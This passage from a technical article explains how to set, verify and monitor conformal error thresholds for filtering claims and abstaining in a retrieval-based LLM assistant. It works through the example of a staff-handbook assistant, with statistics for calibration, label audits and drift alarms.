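where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, an error lowers the working level by 0.0045 and makes the filter stricter. A response without one raises it by 0.0005, so nine good responses cancel one bad one.

The guarantee follows from the fact that $\alpha_t$ can't fall below $-\gamma$. Once it is negative, the filter deletes everything, no error can occur, and the level rises again. Adding up the first $T$ updates then gives

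$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma\,T} .$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.10$, the error rate over the first 1,000 answers is at most 12.1%, however the queries, documents or model change. Gibbs and Candès also prove a lower bound on the error rate, which keeps prediction sets from being too cautious in the long run. The lower bound doesn't carry over to claim filtering, because it requires the loosest setting to produce an error every time, and an unfiltered answer can be entirely true.

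A long-run average is a weak guarantee for any one user. The 121 errors that the bound allows could all come in the week after a policy change, or all concern rare subjects. The system can also offset a run of errors with a run of empty responses. The follow-up *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) acknowledges that much of the original theory beyond this average assumed that the team never updates its model or reference scores.

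The step size is also hard to choose, because a small one reacts slowly and a large one makes the threshold swing. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a later variant that runs several step sizes in parallel and averages their working levels, weighted by past performance. This variant still needs the outcome of every answer.

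Hu and colleagues compared CoFact with adaptive conformal inference, which they gave the true labels. On the gradual medical shift, adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.001 reached 90.9% factuality and kept 63.5% of claims. With 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, it reached 97.5% factuality but kept only 20.7% of claims. The second result doesn't fit the update rule, because with errors in 2.5% of responses, 2,000 updates should have raised the working level from 0.10 to about 0.85, and a filter that lenient would keep most claims. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about adaptive conformal inference.

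Few retrieval systems receive this kind of feedback. Users rarely report whether every claim in an answer was true, and those who complain are not a random sample. A team that has experts check every answer could use the rule, but it would have less need for a filter.

### Abstention when the mix has changed

Weighting also works for systems that withhold whole answers. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, present a method called SCoRE for any loss $L$ between 0 and 1, such as the distance between a generated medical report and an expert's. From the calibration data, it computes for each new query a number $E \ge 0$, called an e-value, such that $\mathbb{E}[L\,E] \le 1$. If the system answers only when $E \ge 1/\alpha$, then

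$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\mathbf 1\{\text{answered}\}\big] \le \mathbb{E}[L\,\alpha E] \le \alpha ,$$

because $\alpha E$ is at least 1 whenever the system answers. This limits the loss averaged over all queries. For a batch of queries, a second version limits the expected average loss per answer given, and counts a batch with no answers as zero. Both versions extend to covariate shift. The guarantee is exact if the team knows the density ratio, and holds only in the limit of large samples if it estimates the ratio.

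Neither version ensures that the system answers anything. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues require both a selective risk of at most $\alpha$ and an answer rate of at least $\beta$ under a shifted query mix. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with a stated confidence or returns none.

Unlabelled new queries are enough to estimate how often the system will answer, but estimating the selective risk requires labelled old queries and their weights. The amount of data needed depends on the slack $s$, the difference between the highest answer rate that the risk limit permits and the rate that the team demands. The number of unlabelled queries needed grows in proportion to $\beta/s^2$, and the number of labelled ones to $\beta/(\kappa s)^2$, where $\kappa$ is how far the error rate of the borderline queries exceeds the risk limit. If the risk limit permits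 the system to answer 70% of queries, demanding 65% instead of 60% means certification needs about four times as many queries of each kind.

Liu and colleagues also prove that some knowledge of the weights is necessary. Suppose the team knows only that no density ratio exceeds some $B$ of 2 or more. If the risk limit and the required answer rate are both 50%, then in some cases with 25 percentage points of slack, any valid procedure refuses at least half the time, no matter how much data it has. Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the queries into groups in advance and assuming that the density ratio is constant within each group. If it isn't, the guarantee has an error that can't be detected from unlabelled queries.

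Even then, estimating the weights requires a lot of data. In a test on 1,024 synthetic settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 with known weights and in 8 with estimated weights, with no violations. In one setting, reliable certification took 16,384 examples with known weights and 1,048,576 with estimated ones, though the two versions also differed in other details. With about a million examples, the procedure always succeeded with four groups, succeeded 72% of the time with eight, and never succeeded with sixteen. A naive rule that treated its estimates as exact certified a threshold in all 1,024 settings and violated its guarantee in at least 662.

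The researchers then calibrated on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and applied the procedure to NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles. The models received the passage, so the experiment did not test retrieval. With a 10% risk limit and a required answer rate of 60%, the procedure refused in all 1,000 runs for each of Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Refusal was correct. Based on NewsQA labels examined later, Llama could answer an estimated 5% of the questions at 10% risk and DeepSeek 21%, both below the required 60%, so more calibration data would not have helped. For Llama, the naive rule approved a threshold in 99.9% of runs, with an actual selective risk of 27.8%. But the procedure also refused in nearly every synthetic setting, so it would probably have refused here even if the target had been achievable.

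### Which guarantee remains

The table assumes that the original calibration was valid. "Same errors per query" means that the chance of an error on any given query has not changed.

| Type of shift | What the team must know | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of named groups, same errors within each | The group of every query, and enough labels in each group | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group, for any mix |
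| New mix of queries, same errors per query | The exact density ratio | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the new mix |
| New mix of queries, same errors per query | A sample of unlabelled new queries, to estimate the ratio | Approximate coverage, with a loss that depends on the quality of the estimate |
| New mix of queries, same errors per query | Only that no query type is more than $B$ times as common | Error rate of at most $B\alpha$ |
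| New mix of queries, with a required answer rate | Groups within which the density ratio is constant | Both limits with stated confidence, or a refusal |
| Any change of limited size | The total variation distance $d$ | Error rate of at most $\alpha + d$ |
| Any change at all | Whether each answer was wrong, soon after giving it | Average error rate close to $\alpha$ or below it over a long run |
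| Query types absent from calibration | That the query is of such a type | None, except for an empty answer |
| More errors on the same queries, by an unknown amount | Nothing, because no new labels exist | None |

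## Setting and maintaining a threshold

A team that wants any of these guarantees has to define an error, label a sample of queries, compute a threshold and notice when it stops working. Little published guidance covers the whole process. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems were still at an early stage, with no agreement on how often to check a system or how to divide the checking between software and people.

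The closest thing to a published recipe is a guide for financial firms from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its system computes a conformal threshold, sends uncertain cases to a person, tracks the size of the model's answer sets and periodically retests the model on labelled questions. The demonstration uses multiple-choice exam questions and an old model, Llama 3 8B, without retrieval. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general procedure for AI agents. A team picks the cheapest rule for human review that meets a reliability target, freezes it and tests it on unused cases. The paper applies this procedure to 750 past clinical-audit cases. Neither source documents a conformal filter in a live retrieval system, so the steps below rest on theory and benchmark experiments.

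The worked example is the assistant that answers employees' questions from the staff handbook. Its team labels 400 live queries, 300 about common subjects such as parental leave and 100 about rare ones such as secondments abroad. A filter deletes doubtful claims, and the team accepts an error level of 10%.

### Naming the error and pricing it

The team has to define an error before it picks a number. Here an error is a filtered response that keeps at least one claim the handbook in force that day doesn't support. A response that keeps a claim found only in the old edition is therefore an error. Omissions and empty responses don't count as errors.

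The level should follow from what errors cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, silence costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 20. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being wrong, giving it costs $20p$ on average, so the system should answer only when

$$20p < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 5\% .$$

C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off for classifiers, and Liu and colleagues trace today's methods for selective answering back to his 1970 paper.

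The 5% limit applies to each answer, whereas $\alpha$ limits an average. Treating them as the same number makes the system answer too often, as this example of 100 queries shows.

| Model's confidence | Queries | Chance of error | Cost of answering | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 1% | 10 | 50 |
| Medium | 30 | 4% | 24 | 30 |
| Low | 20 | 12% | 48 | 20 |

If the system answers every query, 4.1% of its answers are wrong, which satisfies an average limit of 5%. But the low-confidence answers add 48 to the total penalty, and abstaining on those queries would add only 20. Abstaining reduces the total penalty from 82 to 54 and the selective risk to 2.1%. With these penalties, the team should set its average limit near 2%.

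The error rates in such a table are estimates without a guarantee. The team can compute them on a pilot sample, use them to choose $\alpha$, and then rely on calibration to enforce $\alpha$ on average.

Mistakes do less harm in the handbook case because the personnel office confirms every request before it takes effect. Most false claims take a few minutes to correct, so the team accepts a false claim in 10% of responses.

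### Drawing the 400 queries

The queries should be a random sample of recent live traffic. Complaints, questions that developers invent and questions that staff remember contain a different mix of easy and hard queries.

Suppose rare subjects make up 10% of traffic. A random sample of 400 queries would contain only about 40 rare ones, so the team instead draws 300 common queries and 100 rare ones, each at random from its own group. Each group has its own threshold, so setting the thresholds requires no weights. Any figure for the whole service must be weighted, because rare queries are 25% of the sample but only 10% of traffic. Each common query gets a weight of $0.90/0.75 = 1.2$ and each rare one gets $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$. If 80% of common responses and 40% of rare ones still contain a claim after filtering, the raw average is 70% but the figure for live traffic is 76%.

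The team then freezes the system and runs all 400 queries through it. It records the version of the document index, embedding model, retriever, prompt, generator, claim splitter and scorer, along with the generator's temperature and numerical precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that a mismatch in these last two settings alone can break the guarantee, and they recommend publishing results for mismatched settings beside those for matched ones. A team that rents its model should ask the provider for a fixed version.

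### Two thresholds and how far to trust them

After labelling, the team sorts the conformal scores within each group. The threshold for common queries is the 271st of 300 scores, since $\lceil 301 \times 0.9 \rceil = 271$, and the threshold for rare queries is the 91st of 100, since $\lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = 91$. If these thresholds are 0.62 and 0.81, the filter keeps a claim rated 0.70 in an answer about parental leave but deletes a claim with the same rating in an answer about secondments.

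Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how much the true coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. If the queries are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, the coverage at the $k$-th of $n$ scores follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} .$$

The proof replaces each score with the share of all possible scores that lie at or below it. Those shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers has this beta distribution.

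| Group | Rank for 90% on average | Standard deviation of true coverage | Rank for 90% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (300 queries) | 271st | 1.7 points | 279th |
| Rare (100 queries) | 91st | 3.0 points | 96th |

With the ordinary ranks, true coverage is below 90% in nearly half of samples. It is below 85% in 5.5% of samples for the rare group and in fewer than 1% for the common group.

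A team that can't accept those odds can use the ranks in the last column. For each group, the rule finds the lowest rank at which an unsafe threshold would pass at most 5% of the time. If 10% of rare responses would fail at a threshold, the chance of seeing four or fewer failures among 100 calibration responses is 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%. The team can therefore allow four failures instead of nine, which gives the 96th score but removes more content from rare responses. The 281st and 96th scores are enough for both groups to meet the target at once with 95% confidence.

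The same formula gives the number of labelled queries needed in each group, which is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/s^2 - 2$ for a standard deviation of $s$. At $\alpha = 0.10$, that is 223 queries for a standard deviation of two percentage points and 898 for one point. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

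Testing on fresh queries before release adds its own noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of the coverage observed on a finite batch. With 100 rare queries for calibration and 100 more for testing, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 4.2 percentage points. An observed coverage of 84% would therefore be disappointing, but it would not prove that anything is broken.

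If the assistant can also withhold whole answers, the team may want a limit on selective risk. Suppose the team fixes the abstention threshold in advance and finds no errors among 59 independently drawn answers. If the true risk were 5%, the probability of seeing no errors would be $0.95^{59} = 4.8\%$, so the team can state with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. To make the same claim with one error, it needs 93 answers, and with two it needs 124. If the assistant answers only 40 of the 100 rare queries, the lowest limit the team can establish is 7.2%, even with no errors. To choose the threshold using the same data, the team needs a correction such as Learn then Test. Uddin and Bauer, in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use the same kind of binomial limit to decide which queries a cheaper model may handle.

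### Auditing the labels

If a language model labels the claims, the error bound increases by $\varepsilon$, the share of filtered responses that contain a false claim the model labeled as true. People can estimate $\varepsilon$ by reading a random sample of new filtered responses and calculating this share.

The rule of 59 applies here too. If reviewers find no such response among 59, they can say with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 5%, and the bound on the true error rate is about 15%. Showing that $\varepsilon$ is below 3% takes 99 clean responses, and 1% takes 299. To bring the bound back to 10%, the team could calibrate at 7% and verify that $\varepsilon$ is at most 3%. The thresholds would then be the 280th and 94th scores.

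Reviewers should also check some claims that the judge rejected, since wrong rejections cost content.

### Changing the level after seeing the results

Changing the error level after seeing its results breaks the guarantee, just as tuning the scorer on the calibration set does. This happens, for example, when a 10% level leaves rare responses with only 30% of their claims and a manager asks for 20% instead. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who asks for 95% coverage in a yes-or-no problem, finds that most prediction sets contain both answers, and drops to 80%.

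The easiest remedy is to write down a shortlist of levels before looking at the results. If the team lists four levels, say 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, it can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them. For the 10% level, it then uses the 282nd and 97th scores instead of the 279th and 96th. The team can choose any of the four levels afterwards, and the guarantee for its choice still holds with 95% confidence in each group.

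Another remedy is to split the data. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) computes a trade-off curve from one part of the data, which the decision-maker uses to choose a setting, then re-estimates the error at that setting on the other part. Halving the 400 queries would leave 150 common and 50 rare ones for the final thresholds, and the standard deviation for the rare group would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 points. Drawing the curve from a pilot sample would be better because it would keep all 400 queries for calibration. The share of claims kept may still differ slightly on new queries, since the team chose the level to suit the pilot.

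If the team wants complete freedom, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla offer a guarantee for every level at once. The simplest version uses an inequality under which, with confidence $1-\delta$, true coverage at every threshold is at least

$$(\text{share of calibration scores at or below the threshold}) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

(The paper's formula has $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$, which is slightly more cautious.) At 95% confidence, the subtraction is 7.1 points for 300 queries, so 90% coverage requires the 292nd-lowest score. For 100 queries it is 12.2 points, so even the highest score guarantees only 87.8% coverage, and the rare group is too small for this remedy.

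*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) has the user limit the size of the output instead of choosing an error level, which is then determined from the data. It uses e-values to guarantee that the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated level is at most 1 on average. This suits someone who can show only three candidate answers, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

### What to report beside factuality

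A factuality figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much content the responses contain. For each group, the team should also report the non-empty rate, factuality among non-empty responses and the other informativeness measures from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. If the system also labels claims as supported or refuted, the team should report the accuracy of those labels separately, as Jenkins and Cardei recommend.

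For abstention, the team should report the answer rate, the selective risk, and how many of the withheld answers would have been correct. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines "lost value" as abstentions on questions that the ordinary model would have answered correctly. One of its methods withheld about 100 answers per model on average, and only 31.3% of those would have been wrong, so more than two-thirds of the abstentions withheld a correct answer.

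*I-CALM* (2026) measures the same thing by having the model give its best guess after it abstains. The score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. A system that withholds 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones scores 0.45, while one that abstains at random scores about zero, no matter how often it abstains. The score can therefore be used to identify a system that lowers its error rate merely by refusing more.

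Chatrath and colleagues add the amount of human review, the operating cost and the conditions under which the result holds. Their results show why accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the clinical audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

For the handbook assistant, the team should also publish the dates of the sample, the system version, who or what labelled the claims, and whether the 10% is an average or holds with 95% confidence.

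### Monitoring without labels

Checks that don't need labelled data are easy enough to run every day. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes input monitoring as an early warning that can trigger retraining, new data collection or human review.

The team can train a classifier to tell this month's queries from those of the calibration month, then test it on queries it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no difference. The old queries should come from that month's full log, because the 400 labelled ones deliberately include a surplus of rare queries, which the classifier would detect.

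A classifier can miss a small topic that grows quickly. If questions about a new benefit go from 0.1% to 3% of traffic and nothing else changes, even the best possible classifier is right only 51.5% of the time, which can easily happen by chance in a test of 1,000 queries. A count by topic would show about 30 such questions instead of one. Neither method can detect an increase in the system's errors on the same questions.

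Scores and outputs give a second signal. For each group, the team can track the top retrieval similarity, the claim ratings, the share of claims kept and the non-empty rate. AWS tracks the average size of the answer set for the same purpose. When its demonstration added hard questions, the average set grew from 1.62 to 2.28 answers, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 62%, and the share of questions sent to a person rose from 41% to 59%. But AWS had picked the hard questions because the model was least confident about them, and set size depends on that same confidence, so the average size was almost certain to rise.

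Monitoring scores for drift would miss confident errors. For example, an outdated claim of sixteen weeks' leave would keep its rating of 0.9, so its score would not drift.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm when scores drift, with a known false-alarm rate. For each new query, the method computes a p-value from the rank of its score among earlier ones, so an unusually high score gets a low p-value. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets on the next p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are uniform and no betting strategy makes money on average. Rising wealth is therefore evidence of a change. If there has been no change, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $c$ units is at most $1/c$, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. With one of the paper's betting functions, a bet on low values multiplies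 the gambler's wealth by 1.4 when the p-value is 0.1, so 14 such results in a row trigger the alarm.

*WATCH* runs two of these tests. One examines only the inputs. The other examines scores that depend on the right answer, and reweights the old data to allow for a mild change in inputs. If the second test raises an alarm and the first has detected nothing, the likely cause is a change in errors rather than in queries. In a retrieval system, the second test can run only on labelled queries.

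These tests can also become slower to detect a change the longer they run. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* explains that when the method ranks each score among all earlier ones, scores after the change gradually make later ones look normal. Comparing with a fixed reference set avoids this, but one such method took about nine times as long to detect a change that came after 4,000 normal queries. The team could restart the test each month, but twelve restarts at an alarm level of 100 raise the chance of a false alarm over the year to as much as 12%.

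### Random labelled audits

Only labels can show whether the error rate is still near 10%, so each month the team should have people check a random sample of responses from each group.

Small audits often miss increases in the error rate. If the rate on rare queries doubles from 10% to 20%, a team that audits 50 responses and raises an alarm at ten errors detects the change only 56% of the time. With 100 responses and an alarm at 17 errors, it detects the change 81% of the time. The larger audit has a false-alarm rate of 2% if the true error rate started at exactly 10%. But the threshold for rare queries was set using only 100 queries, so the starting rate is uncertain, and the chance of a false alarm in the first 100-response audit is about 7%.

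An audit alarm should respond only to harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether the average risk since launch has risen too far above its normal level. This average reacts more slowly the longer a system has run. After 900 audited answers with a 10% error rate, another 100 with a 30% error rate raise the average only to 12%, so the team should also check each month separately.

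An audit won't catch errors that its human or model labelers miss, so somebody also has to compare the indexed handbook with current policy.

### When to recalibrate, search again or stop

No tested audit schedule exists, so the team has to choose one based on its own traffic. If the assistant answers 10,000 queries a month and its error rate rises from 10% to 20% just after a monthly audit, users will get about 1,000 extra bad responses before the next one. Some events should prompt action immediately rather than at the next audit.

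| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A new model, prompt, retriever, claim splitter, scorer or setting | Rerun the labelled queries, label the new claims and recalibrate before release |
| A change in company policy | Update the documents, rerun the labelled queries, correct the labels and recalibrate |
| More rare queries, with no more errors within either group | Keep both thresholds and update the weights for overall figures |
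| Audit errors well above 10%, cause unknown | Raise the threshold immediately, label fresh queries and recalibrate |
| A kind of query that the calibration set lacks | Pass it to a person or abstain until the team has labelled enough examples |
| No good passage for one query | Rewrite the question and retrieve again |
| An answer still too doubtful after the second search | Pass it to a person or abstain, whichever costs less |

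The team can reuse its 400 queries for a new version only if developers didn't use them to improve that version. It also has to replace old queries with recent ones as traffic changes. If the assistant also filters passages, the team should test each new retriever with the diagnostic that Geissler and colleagues propose, which measures the share of questions with at least one chunk above the cut-off. On the eManual dataset, that share was 82.7% instead of the expected 90%, and filtering lowered the share of consistent answers from 78.4% to 69.2%.

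Raising the threshold is a temporary fix and carries no guarantee. Moving it from the 91st to the 96th score in the rare group helps if the new false claims have middling ratings. It won't remove a false claim of "sixteen weeks" rated 0.9, which can only be fixed by correcting the document.

The team must calibrate the system with any second search enabled, because that search changes which answers the system gives. The team should also limit the number of searches, since each one is another chance to find a passage that looks relevant but isn't.

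The choice between human review and abstaining depends on their costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20, abstaining costs 1, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes costs 0.4 per query. The assistant should then send the reviewer every answer with more than a 2% chance of error, and abstain only when no reviewer is available. If a review costs 3, abstaining costs less, and the assistant should tell the employee that it can't answer and whom to ask.
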